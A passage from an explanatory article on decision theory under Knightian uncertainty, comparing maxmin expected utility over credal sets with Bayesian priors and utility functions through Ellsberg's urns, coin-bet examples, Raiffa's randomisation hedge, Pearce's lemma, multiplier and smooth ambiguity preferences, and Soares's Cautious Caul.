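# Imprecise probabilities, ambiguity aversion and infra-Bayesian agents: whether worst-case caution differs from Bayesian caution

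## Knightian uncertainty and the decision rules being compared

Imprecise probability is the study of agents who represent their uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have each developed versions of it, mostly for situations in which the evidence is too thin or conflicting to support a single probability. One well-known way for such an agent to be cautious is to score each option by its worst expected value over the set and choose the option with the best score. A Bayesian agent, who follows the standard theory of rational choice, can also be cautious, for example by using a pessimistic probability or a utility function that weighs losses heavily. Decision theorists have long asked whether these are enough to reproduce the worst-case agent's caution. The question matters again for infra-Bayesianism, a theory of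 learning agents that starts from sets of this kind.

### Risk, uncertainty and the single prior

The subject rests on the American economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for cases where people don't know this distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with similar instances. Knightian uncertainty, which later writers also call ambiguity, is uncertainty for which the agent has no grounds to assign one precise probability.

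Knightian uncertainty can arise in everyday situations. In their survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe a couple who look up their ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. Both are 70-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood pressure readings. The husband's estimated risk ranges from 25% to 53%, and the wife's from 11% to 27%. Each calculator uses real data and respectable statistics, but the researchers who built it had to choose the variables, database and estimation method, and different choices gave different estimates.

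Knight thought that a person facing a single isolated case turns his opinion into a fraction and regards it like any other probability, so that there is "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". He had reservations about this, but it is close to what Bayesian theory later required. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets the person would accept. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as though maximising expected utility under some probability distribution, whether or not statistics are available to support that distribution.

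Savage's framework needs little apparatus. A state *s* is one full way the relevant facts might turn out. An act *f* yields an outcome *f(s)* in each state, a utility function *u* attaches a number to each outcome, and the agent's prior *p* attaches a probability to each state. Subjective expected utility is then

SEU(*f*) = Σ*ₛ* *p(s)* · *u(f(s))*,

and the agent picks the act for which this sum is largest. A Bayesian maximiser is an agent that chooses in this way and revises its prior by Bayes' rule: when evidence arrives, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales so that the total is one. Savage's theorem leaves open which prior to hold. Gilboa and Marinacci count this against the theory, since the husband with five website estimates would have to pick a number more or less arbitrarily and then stake weighty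 decisions on it.

### Two urns

Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a choice for which Knight's remark about conduct does not hold. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls, but the person choosing knows nothing about the ratio. They win $100 if they draw a ball of the winning colour. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But when Ellsberg asked which urn they would rather draw from, the majority chose the 50/50 urn when red was the winning colour, and chose it again when black was.

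No prior fits both answers. A person who prefers the known urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black must give each color a probability below one half in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must sum to one. Changing the utility function does not help, because every bet pays either the same prize or nothing, and all that matters is that the prize is better than nothing.

Ellsberg discovered late in his work that Knight had described nearly the same pair of urns. Knight had guessed that a man who did not know the mix would have to act as if the chances were equal. A little evidence did not remove the effect. People who had seen a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red, would pay somewhat more to draw from it, but still much less than they would pay to draw from the urn with the known mix. Ellsberg attributed the difference to the amount, type, reliability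 and unanimity of the information, a property he called ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones.

### The worst expected value over a set

One response is to give up the single number. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a review written for a handbook of rationality, presents sets of probabilities as the natural way to let an agent express ignorance that a precise prior would hide. A credal set *C* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent the agent's uncertainty. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member; "closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so that there is a worst member to find. The lower expectation of an act is the smallest expected utility it has under any distribution in the set:

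L(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ*ₛ* *p(s)* · *u(f(s))*.

Maxmin expected utility picks the act with the highest L. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 that an agent whose preferences satisfy axioms somewhat weaker than the Bayesian ones behaves as though it followed this rule, using a set of probability distributions that its preferences uniquely determine. If the set has only one member, L is ordinary expected utility and the agent is a Bayesian.

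A coin shows how the rule works. All the agent knows is that its chance of heads lies somewhere in the interval [0.4, 0.6]. Somebody offers a bet that costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and there is a matching bet on tails. For sums this small, let utility equal money. If the chance of heads is *p*, the heads bet is worth 110*p* − 50 cents on average, which gives these values in cents:

| Offer | If *p* = 0.4 | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 0.6 | Lower expectation |
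|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | −6 | +5 | +16 | −6 |
| Tails bet | +16 | +5 | −6 | −6 |
| Both bets | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin agent refuses the heads bet and the tails bet when each is offered alone, but accepts the two together, because the pair costs a dollar and returns 110 cents however the coin lands. The agent evaluates each separate bet using the worst distribution for that bet, which is *p* = 0.4 for heads and *p* = 0.6 for tails. No single distribution is the worst case for both, so the lower expectation of the pair exceeds the sum of the separate lower expectations. Using a different distribution for each bet also explains why the agent prefers the known urn. If its probabilities for the unknown urn range from 0.4 to 0.6, it values a bet on either colour there at 0.4 of the prize, and a bet on the known urn at 0.5.

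The maxmin rule ranks bets by their worst *expected value*, not their worst *outcome*. Ellsberg pointed out that an agent who considered only the worst outcome would be indifferent between the urns, because each bet could win nothing. A maxmin agent, by contrast, is willing to risk 50 cents on a coin it knows to be fair.

An agent with a credal set need not use maxmin. Hill reviews two related rules. Leonid Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values, with weight α on the worst. An agent using it accepts the heads bet if −6α + 16(1 − α) is positive, which holds for any α below about 0.73. Under Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, an agent prefers one act to another only if every distribution in the set agrees, so it has no preference between taking the heads bet and refusing it. Much of the caution discussed here therefore comes from taking the minimum,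 and would vanish under another rule applied to the same set.

Some of the maxmin agent's caution comes from the size of its set of priors, *C*. If *C* allowed every mix in the unknown urn from no black balls to all black, the agent would rather bet on black from an urn known to have one black ball in a hundred than from the unknown urn. Hill observes that an agent who finds this absurd can use [0.4, 0.6] instead, but it is then unclear whether the narrower interval expresses a further belief about the urn or merely a greater tolerance for not knowing. Among maxmin agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when its set contains the other's, so the set represents both belief and caution. A Bayesian represents beliefs with a prior and tastes with a utility function, so anyone who wants a Bayesian copy of the maxmin agent has to decide whether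 to put the caution in the prior or the utility function.

### Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion

The obvious candidate is the utility function, since Bayesians already use it to model risk aversion, a preference for getting a gamble's average payoff for certain over taking the gamble. A risk-averse agent may well refuse the heads bet, refuse the tails bet and accept both together for a guaranteed gain of 10 cents, so those three offers can't distinguish it from the maxmin agent.

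A fourth offer, the same bet on a coin known to be fair, separates them. The maxmin agent takes it, for an expected gain of 5 cents. Let *g* be the utility a Bayesian would gain by winning 60 cents net, *l* the utility it would lose by losing 50, and *p* its probability of heads on the unknown coin. Refusing heads means *pg* < (1 − *p*)*l*, and refusing tails means (1 − *p*)*g* < *pl*. Adding these inequalities gives *g* < *l*, but accepting the bet on the fair coin requires *g* > *l*. So a Bayesian whose utility depends only on the money can match either the refusals on the unknown coin or the acceptance on the fair one, but not both, whatever its prior. Risk aversion responds to the spread in outcomes, which is the same for both coins, while ambiguity aversion responds to how well the agent knows the odds.

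Ambiguity aversion is common among people but not universal. Ellsberg informally gathered a large number of answers, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions" in his words, and noted that a small minority preferred the unknown urn. Controlled experiments have since supported his finding for the two-colour choice. Gilboa and Marinacci call the evidence that many subjects choose this way overwhelming, though they treat gambling as an important exception. The pattern also depends on the odds. Hill reports that with ten possible colours, people tend to bet on the *unknown* urn. A maxmin agent who treats the colours alike could never prefer that urn, because the lowest probabilities of the ten colours cannot add up to more than one, so none of them can exceed the known urn's one in ten. Maxmin is therefore at best a partial description of how people choose, and how people choose does not settle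 whether it is a sensible rule for an agent to follow.

### What it would mean to reproduce the caution

Suppose an agent with a credal set *C* and a utility function *u* chooses by maxmin. Whether a Bayesian maximiser with some prior *q* and some utility function *v* can reproduce the agent's behaviour depends on whether it must match one choice, a pattern of choices or a guarantee.

A Bayesian can easily match the maxmin agent's refusal of the heads bet. A Bayesian who puts the chance of heads at 0.4 values the bet at −6 cents and refuses it, and so would a Bayesian with any probability below about 0.45. An observer who saw only this refusal could not tell which kind of agent had made it.

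To match a pattern, the Bayesian must make the same choices across many problems while *q* and *v* stay fixed. The Bayesian with 0.4 fails at the next offer, because it values the tails bet at 16 cents. If utility equals money, no other prior does better, because the two bets are worth 10 cents together under any *p*, so at least one is always worth 5 cents or more. A different utility function can make the Bayesian refuse both bets, but it will then also refuse the same bet on a fair coin, which the maxmin agent accepts. A single urn with three colours causes similar trouble. The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a separate problem. A maxmin agent that expects both offers and chooses a policy (a complete plan for what to do after every possible history) at the outset will plan to accept both, for the sure 10 cents, but one that considers each offer by itself will turn down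 both.

The maxmin agent's expected utility will be no lower than its lower expectation, whichever distribution in *C* is the true one. A guarantee like this concerns performance and may leave open which choices the agent makes. If the agent can take at most one of the two bets and tosses its own fair coin to decide which, it expects 5 cents whatever the chance of heads on the coin it is betting on, provided nobody can adjust that chance after seeing the fair coin's result. Gilboa and Marinacci mention the same use of a coin toss for the unknown urn, where it turns a bet at unknown odds into one at even odds.

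The least favourable prior is the distribution in the credal set under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. Here it is *p* = 0.5, and a Bayesian who holds that prior expects 5 cents, the same amount that the maxmin agent can guarantee. But holding the prior does not guarantee this floor, because the Bayesian is indifferent between betting on heads, betting on tails and choosing between them by a coin toss. If it bets on heads and the true chance of heads is 0.4, it loses 6 cents on average.

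A guarantee can also limit regret, the amount by which an agent's earnings fall short of a stated benchmark. Regret therefore depends on the benchmark. When the chance of heads is 0.6, an agent who refuses both bets has an expected regret of 16 cents relative to someone who knows that chance and picks the better bet, and an agent who chooses between the bets by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of 11 cents. The agent who tosses has no expected regret relative to refusing both bets.

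## The case that a suitable prior or utility gives the same choices

A Bayesian can try to copy a maxmin agent by adjusting its own prior or utility function. If the maxmin agent can randomise, adjusting the prior works better than one would expect from the coin bets. Adjusting the utility function exactly reproduces the choices of one kind of worst-case agent, but not those of the kind with a fixed credal set.

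### Letting a coin choose the bet

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone with a fair coin can remove the ambiguity in the unknown urn. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) explains his reply with slightly altered urns. The known urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each white or black, and the agent knows nothing about the mix. The agent can bet on white from the known urn or on either color from the unknown urn. A win is worth 1 unit of utility and a loss 0.

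A maxmin agent that regards every mix as possible values the first of these bets at 0.49 and the other two at 0, because for each colour there is a mix with no balls of that colour. It therefore bets on the known urn. No Bayesian would do this, because if *p* is the Bayesian's probability of drawing black from the unknown urn, the two bets on that urn are worth *p* and 1 − *p*, and the larger of these is at least 0.5. If the known urn held 50 white balls instead of 49, a Bayesian with *p* = 0.5 would be indifferent between all three bets and could choose the known urn without being ambiguity-averse.

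Raiffa suggested tossing a fair coin and betting on black from the unknown urn if it lands heads, and on white if it lands tails. This gives an even chance of winning whichever color is drawn, so the mix of balls in the urn makes no difference.

| Choice | Utility if the unknown urn yields black | Utility if it yields white | Lower expectation | Expected utility if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
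| White from the known urn | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Black from the unknown urn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| White from the unknown urn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin decides the colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Once the coin is available, the maxmin agent chooses it over the known urn. A Bayesian with *p* = 0.5 could also choose the coin, since no other option has a higher expected utility under that prior. So the maxmin agent no longer makes the one choice that no Bayesian could make.

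### Wald's theorem and Pearce's lemma

This is an instance of a general result that began in statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered a statistician who must choose a procedure for turning data into decisions. Each procedure has a risk, or expected loss, that depends on an unknown parameter. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not optimal under any prior over the parameter, there is one that is optimal under some prior and whose risk is no higher at any value of the parameter.

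In 1984 the economist David Pearce proved a version for games that carries over directly to choices between acts. One act strictly dominates another if it has higher expected utility in every state. A randomised act picks one of the available acts with fixed probabilities. Pearce's lemma is that, with finitely many acts and states, an act maximises expected utility under some probability distribution over the states if and only if no randomised act strictly dominates it.

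The harder half is finding the belief, which one can do geometrically by plotting each act as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different states.

1. The randomised acts fill in the space between these points, so together with the original acts they form a convex set *K*.
2. Take an act *a* that no randomised act strictly dominates. Let *D* be the set of all points that are better than *a* in every state. *D* is also convex, and by assumption it has no point in common with *K*.
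3. Two convex sets that do not overlap always have a hyperplane between them (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three). Since *a* belongs to *K* and lies on the edge of *D*, the hyperplane passes through *a*.
4. All the points on a hyperplane have the same weighted sum of coordinates, for some fixed weights. None of the weights can be negative, because *D* extends upwards without limit in every coordinate, and a negative weight would put its distant points on the wrong side. The weights can therefore be rescaled to add up to one, which makes them probabilities.
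5. Every point of *K* lies on or below the hyperplane. So no available act, randomised or not, has higher expected utility than *a* under these probabilities.

For the other half, suppose that a randomised act is better than *a* in every state, and so has higher expected utility than *a* under every prior. Its expected utility is an average over the acts it mixes, so under each prior at least one of those acts also beats *a*, and *a* is not a best reply to any prior. In the urn problem, the line through the two bets on the unknown urn gives equal weight to black and white, and the bet on the known urn lies just below it. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, prove a more general version that allows infinitely many acts and states, using a minimax theorem instead of the picture.

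Kuzmics (2017) applied Wald's theorem to ambiguity aversion in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concluding that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that disagree with subjective expected utility but always chooses as though maximising it, even when using Wald's own worst-case rule. A maxmin agent never picks a strictly dominated act. If one act is better than another by at least some positive margin in every state, its expected utility is higher by at least that margin under every distribution in the credal set, so its lower expectation is higher too. When every randomised act is available, no act strictly dominates the one the agent picks, and Pearce's lemma therefore gives a prior under which that act maximises expected utility.

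Little in this argument is specific to maxmin. Greinecker and Kuzmics list many other models of ambiguity aversion to which it applies because they also rule out dominated choices, and note that it fails for a few models that are more psychological and allow such choices.

The conclusion applies only to the agents' choices, not to their full rankings of the options. In the urn problem, the maxmin agent ranks the known urn above a bet on black from the unknown one, and a Bayesian with *p* = 0.5 ranks them in the opposite order. But an observer who sees only what each agent chooses from the full menu will not see this disagreement, since both may take the coin.

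### The least favourable prior

For a maxmin agent it is possible to say more about which prior does the job. Write *U*(α, *p*) for the expected utility of a randomised act α under the distribution *p*. If the credal set *C* is closed and convex and every randomised act is available, then

max over α of min over *p* in *C* of *U*(α, *p*) = min over *p* in *C* of max over α of *U*(α, *p*).

The left side is the most an agent can guarantee when it has to choose before learning *p*. The right side is the most it could get if it learned *p* first, for the *p* that makes this amount smallest. Knowing *p* can't hurt, so the left side is never larger than the right. The minimax theorem makes them equal, but only if the agent can randomise. In the urn problem, the left side is 0.49 without the coin and 0.5 with it, while the right side is 0.5 either way.

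Let *V* be the common value, α\* the maxmin agent's choice and *p*\* a distribution that attains the minimum on the right. *p*\* is called the least favourable prior. The expected utility of α\* under *p*\* cannot be less than *V*, because α\* guarantees *V* under every distribution in *C*. It cannot be more than *V* either, because *V* is the most that any act achieves under *p*\*. So α\* is optimal for a Bayesian whose prior is *p*\*. The maxmin agent had not ruled out this prior, because it belongs to the credal set. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a similar result for a wide range of models that use sets of distributions.

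The least favourable prior changes with the prizes, so it is not an estimate of what is in the urn. Suppose that a win on black from the unknown urn is worth 3 and a win on white is worth 1. If every mix is possible, the least favourable prior gives black a probability of one quarter, because both bets are then worth 0.75 and the agent gains least from choosing well. With equal prizes the probability would be a half, so tripling the prize for black lowers it to a quarter without any new information about the balls.

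The least favourable prior also changes with the menu. In the example of the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins. If the agent can only bet on heads or refuse, every prior that puts heads between 0.4 and about 0.455 is least favourable, because refusing is then its best option. If it can only bet on tails or refuse, the least favourable priors run from about 0.545 to 0.6. These ranges do not overlap, so Wald and Pearce give the Bayesian a prior for each problem that reproduces the maxmin agent's choice there, but not one prior that works for every problem.

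An important exception is an agent that chooses a complete policy at the outset. It faces a single problem, however many decisions the policy covers. If it can also randomise between policies, one prior justifies every decision in the policy it chooses, much as one prior justifies the trades of an investor who decides beforehand how much to buy at every price.

### Why the prior does not pick out the coin

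Even within a single problem, a suitable prior does not guarantee the same choice. As with the coin bets, a Bayesian with the least favourable prior, here *p* = 0.5, is indifferent between the hedge and the bets that the hedge mixes. It may therefore bet on black from the unknown urn instead of tossing the coin, and it will then certainly lose if the urn is all white.

Choosing a slightly different prior makes this worse. The Bayesian strictly prefers black if *p* is above 0.5 and white if *p* is below 0.5. The coin's expected utility is the average of the two bets' expected utilities, so it can equal that of the better bet but never exceed it. In general, no prior can make a randomised act the *only* best choice.

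Battigalli (2024), in *Notes on Expected Utility and Uncertainty Aversion*, illustrates the difference between subjective expected utility and maxmin with two people and an urn of ten balls in two colours. Each person names a colour and receives 3 if a ball of that colour is drawn. One person is certain that the urn has five balls of each colour. The other thinks that it may have four, five or six red balls, and considers these equally likely. Both give red a probability of one half. Under subjective expected utility only this probability matters, so both are indifferent between betting on red, betting on the other colour and letting any lottery choose between the two. Under maxmin, the person who is unsure about the urn strictly prefers to let a fair coin choose the colour, because this has an expected payoff of 1.5 for any of the three urns, while a bet on either colour could have an expected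 payoff as low as 1.2.

One could require the Bayesian to break ties in favour of the act with the highest lower expectation, but applying that rule would mean using the credal set and the minimum expectation over it, which the prior was supposed to replace.

Suppose that using the only available coin reduces utility by 0.005. Tossing it is then worth 0.495 whatever the mix of colours, which is more than the 0.49 from the known urn but less than the 0.5 or more that a Bayesian expects from the better of the two colours. The maxmin agent would toss the coin, but no Bayesian would. Kuzmics's conclusion therefore depends on randomisation not reducing utility.

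Ties do not always arise. In the earlier urn, a win on black is worth 3 and a win on white 1. If the agent knows that the share of black balls is between 0.4 and 0.6, the least favourable prior is now 0.4, at the edge of the set. Under that prior, a bet on black is worth 1.2 and a bet on white 0.6, so the maxmin agent and the Bayesian both strictly prefer black. The prior fails to single out the maxmin agent's choice when that choice is a hedge between acts.

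### Whether the coin really helps

Raiffa's hedge also requires the agent to stick to the result of the toss. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent can still change its mind. A bet on black now has a worst case of 0, while another toss is worth 0.5, so a maxmin agent would rather toss again, and the same is true after every toss. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, include this among the reasons why an ambiguity-averse person might still bet on the known urn. A Bayesian avoids the problem because it was willing to make either bet from the start.

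The value of the hedge also depends on how the agent combines the coin with the urn. If it first works out the chance of winning for each colour of ball, it gets 0.5 both times and values the hedge at 0.5. If it first works out the lower expectation of the bet that follows each side of the coin, it gets 0 both times and values the hedge at 0. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the standard framework assumes uncertainty about the world resolves before the randomising device does. The assumption is harmless for subjective expected utility, but it excludes some plausible patterns of ambiguity aversion. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, derives from the agent's preferences how far it believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty.

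Kuzmics and colleagues tested the hedge on people, using the urn with 49 winning balls. Some subjects had only the three bets, while others could also choose a coin that a third party would toss after the draw, with the experimenter carrying out the result. Among subjects who received no further explanation, 45% of those without the coin option and 37% of those with it bet on the known urn, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other subjects watched two short videos before choosing. One explained that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes up, and the other explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Among these subjects, 58% of those without the coin option bet on the known urn, but only 23% of those with it did.

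The gap after the videos is large and statistically significant, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that people who understand the hedge are more willing to use it when someone else holds them to the coin's result. Few seem to treat tossing a coin in their head as a substitute. So Kuzmics's theorem describes people who are bound by a coin's result better than it describes people in general.

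The same theorem is a problem for experimenters, who often ask for several decisions and pay for one at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* reviews arguments that this practice makes ambiguity aversion impossible to observe. A subject who bets on an event in one question and against it in another already has Raiffa's hedge, because the experimenter's random draw serves as the coin flip. Kuzmics and colleagues avoided this problem by paying each subject for a single choice.

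### Ordinary risk aversion over many bets

The other way to copy the maxmin agent is through the utility function. With single tosses, a Bayesian whose utility depends only on money cannot refuse both bets on the unknown coin yet accept the same bet on a fair one. But it can if it has to commit to a long series of tosses.

Suppose each offer covers 10,000 tosses of the same coin, and the Bayesian thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Betting on heads every time loses about $600 if the chance is 0.4 and gains about $1,600 if it is 0.6. If the Bayesian weighs each dollar of overall loss three times as heavily as a dollar of gain, the series is worth ½(−1,800) + ½(1,600) = −100, so it refuses. It refuses the tails series for the same reason. It accepts the two together, because they bring in a certain $1,000. It also accepts a series on a coin known to be fair, which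 gains about $500 with a standard deviation of only $55. The Bayesian therefore makes the same four choices as the maxmin agent, using one prior and one ordinary utility function.

The unknown coin is riskier here because its bias affects every toss in the same direction, so the losses don't cancel out. *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) applies this kind of reasoning to an agent unsure about a parameter that governs its future income. The agent may take precautions that look excessive to an outsider, and whether its uncertainty reduces to ordinary risk depends on how well it can smooth its consumption over time. Some apparent ambiguity aversion may therefore be ordinary risk aversion about a quantity that matters repeatedly. This doesn't explain ambiguity aversion with Ellsberg's urns, where the agent draws only once.

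### Multiplier preferences

Economists have also found a form of worst-case reasoning that is mathematically the same as having a more curved utility function. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 2001 for agents who have a best guess about the right probabilities but don't fully trust it. Call the best guess *p*. The agent considers every other distribution *q* as well, but adds a penalty that grows with the distance between *q* and *p*. It values an act with utilities *u* at

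min over *q* of { E_q[*u*] + θ · KL(*q*‖*p*) },

where E_q is the average under *q*. The distance KL(*q*‖*p*), called the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over states of *q(s)* · log(*q(s)*/*p(s)*). It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The number θ measures how far the agent trusts its best guess. As θ grows, departures from *p* become more expensive and the agent approaches ordinary expected utility.

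The minimum has a simple closed form. Let *Z* = E_p[exp(−*u*/θ)], and define a new distribution *q*\* by

*q*\*(*s*) = *p(s)* · exp(−*u(s)*/θ) / *Z*.

This takes the best guess and shifts weight towards the states where the act does badly. Taking logarithms of the definition and substituting them into KL(*q*‖*q*\*) gives, for any *q*,

E_q[*u*] + θ · KL(*q*‖*p*) = θ · KL(*q*‖*q*\*) − θ log *Z*.

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when *q* = *q*\*. Hence

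min over *q* of { E_q[*u*] + θ · KL(*q*‖*p*) } = −θ log E_p[exp(−*u*/θ)].

If a bet yields a utility of 0 or 1 at even odds and θ = 0.5, then *Z* is the average of 1 and exp(−2), about 0.568, and the value of the bet is −0.5 · log 0.568, about 0.283. The agent behaves as though the chance of winning had fallen from 0.5 to about 0.119. The expected utility at that probability is also about 0.119, and the penalty term adds about 0.164, which brings the value to 0.283.

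The right side of the identity, −θ log E_p[exp(−*u*/θ)], no longer contains a minimum. It ranks acts in the same order as the average of −exp(−*u*/θ) under *p*, which is expected utility with a fixed prior and a more concave utility function. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) explains that an observer who sees only bets on events with unknown probabilities therefore cannot distinguish an agent that fears its model is wrong from one that is merely very averse to risk. This is a much stronger match than Pearce's lemma provides, because the Bayesian keeps one prior and one utility function across all these problems.

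The observer can tell a multiplier agent from a Bayesian by adding bets with known odds. A multiplier agent applies *u* to bets with known odds and the more concave function only to bets on unknown events. It values a win at known even odds at 0.5 and the unknown bet at 0.283, so it prefers Ellsberg's known urn. A Bayesian uses a single utility function for both bets and values them equally. Strzalecki shows how to use the gap to measure θ. If $100 is one unit of utility, a person who would accept $50 in place of a $100 bet on the known urn, and $28.30 in place of the same bet on the unknown one, has linear utility over that range and a θ of 0.5.

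### Why a fixed credal set is different

A fixed credal set fits the same scheme, with a penalty of zero for distributions inside the set and an infinite penalty for those outside. Strzalecki's main theorem implies that this penalty cannot be replaced by a more curved utility function. Among a broad family of penalties, relative entropy is the only one whose worst-case rule can be rewritten as the expectation, under a single prior, of some function of utility. Ordinary expected utility counts as the limiting case in which θ is infinite. The proof assumes at least three separate events that matter to the agent's choices.

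Changing the stakes shows why. If the prize in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.1 and θ stays at 0.5, the distorted chance of winning rises from 0.119 to 0.450, because so small a prize no longer justifies the penalty for a distribution far from the best guess. The bet is now worth 0.0475, close to its mean of 0.05. A maxmin agent whose set allows chances between 0.119 and 0.881 uses 0.119 at both stakes, so it discounts a tiny bet by the same proportion as a large one. A smooth utility function cannot do this, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval.

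Hansen and Sargent also considered the fixed set of all distributions within a given relative entropy of the best guess. For any single problem, one can usually choose θ so that the penalty leads to the same worst distribution as the set, but θ then has to change with the problem. If the prize is ten times larger, θ must also be ten times larger to keep the distorted chance at 0.119. Strzalecki notes that economists mostly use the penalty version in applications because it is easier to work with, so many published models of "robust" agents use the version that a Bayesian can imitate most closely.

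### The smooth ambiguity model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed another model in 2005, which keeps the Bayesian's belief but applies a second utility function to it. The agent has a probability μ(σ) for each distribution σ that it thinks possible. It works out the expected utility of an act under each σ, transforms the result with an increasing concave function φ, and averages:

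*V*(*f*) = Σ over σ of μ(σ) · φ( Σ*ₛ* σ(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) ).

The function *u* represents the agent's attitude to risk, and φ represents its attitude to not knowing the odds. If φ is a straight line, only the average probabilities matter and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

This model can reproduce all four answers to the coin offers with single tosses. Let utility equal money in cents, let the agent think that heads chances of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, and let φ(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/10). The heads bet has an expected value of −6 or +16 cents, depending on the coin. Averaging the φ-transformed values makes the bet equivalent to a sure loss of about 0.1 cents, so the agent refuses it and, by the same calculation, the tails bet. Under either distribution, taking both bets yields 10 cents and the bet on a fair coin has an expected value of 5 cents, so the agent accepts these offers.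 With this φ, the model is again the multiplier formula, with the penalty on beliefs about *which coin it is*. The agent acts as though there were a 90% chance that it had the worse coin for its bet.

The smooth agent stops matching the maxmin agent when the stakes are small enough. At a tenth of the size, the heads bet has an expected value of −0.6 or +1.6 cents, and the smooth agent values it at about +0.4 cents and accepts. The maxmin agent refuses it at any size. A more sharply curved φ lowers the stakes at which the smooth agent starts to accept, and in the limit the formula approaches maxmin over the distributions the agent thinks possible.

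However, the maxmin and smooth models never quite coincide. Battigalli and colleagues give an example with two states and no randomisation, in which one act pays ⅓ in both states and another pays ⅓ in one state and more in the other. A maxmin agent who allows for every distribution over the states is indifferent between the acts and may choose the worse one, which no smooth agent would choose, whatever its belief.

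Whether the smooth agent is a Bayesian depends on what counts as an outcome. If the states are the possible coins and an outcome is a lottery at known odds, the agent maximises the expectation of φ under one prior, as Savage required. If the outcomes are amounts of money, the agent is not a Bayesian, because it treats a single toss of a coin known to be fair differently from a single toss of a coin that is equally likely to favour either side. A Bayesian with utility over money treats the two tosses alike.

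### Cautious Caul

A last way to put the caution into the utility function does reproduce a fixed credal set exactly. Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, describes an imaginary agent, Cautious Caul, who regards ambiguity as a fact about the world and not as a lack of information. When Caul knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, he believes that a world exists for each chance in that range, with a part of himself in every one. He cares only about the part in the least convenient world, where his chosen action has the worst odds.

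Caul's answers are those of the maxmin agent. If he bets on heads, he cares only about the world where heads has a chance of 0.4, and if he bets on tails, only about the world where it has a chance of 0.6, so he refuses each bet alone. He accepts the pair, which gains the same amount in every world. Caul always chooses the action with the highest utility by his own lights, and that utility equals the lower expectation of the money. (Another of Soares's agents, Paranoid Perry, makes the same choices because he believes that nature picks the coin after seeing his bet.)

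One can object that a utility function should not depend on the action. In Savage's theory, utility depends only on the outcome, so winning 60 cents is worth the same whichever bet it came from. If utility could vary freely with the action, the theory would not rule out any behaviour, because one could make any behaviour maximise expected utility by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

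Caul can reply that if all the worlds exist, the outcome of a bet is a list of what happens in each world, rather than a single payment. His utility is the smallest expected payment on that list. Any two actions that lead to the same list have the same utility, so his utility depends on the action only through its outcome, as a utility function should. His preference resembles judging a policy by how it treats the worst-off person, which is unusual but not incoherent.

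The reply works only if the worlds are real. An ordinary person who is unsure about a coin's bias believes that it has one bias and that the other possibilities are false. For that person, the list describes the bet under each hypothesis and is not itself an outcome. Attaching utility to it amounts to adopting the maxmin rule and calling the lower expectation "utility". The prior also doesn't affect the choice, since each action leads to its list for certain. Savage derived an agent's probabilities from its choices between acts that attach the same outcomes to different states, and Caul's lists leave no such states to compare.

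## The case that no single prior and utility will do

When a maxmin agent can randomise freely, a Bayesian can copy its choice in any one problem but may need a different prior for the next. Economists who study ambiguity think this possible need for different priors is the important point. They describe pairs of sensible-looking choices that no single prior and utility function can explain, and they deny that a rational agent needs a single prior.

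### An urn with three colours

Ellsberg's 1961 paper contains another experiment with only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. They then choose between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow", for the same prize. Many people choose red and then "black or yellow", the two bets whose chances they know to be 1/3 and 2/3.

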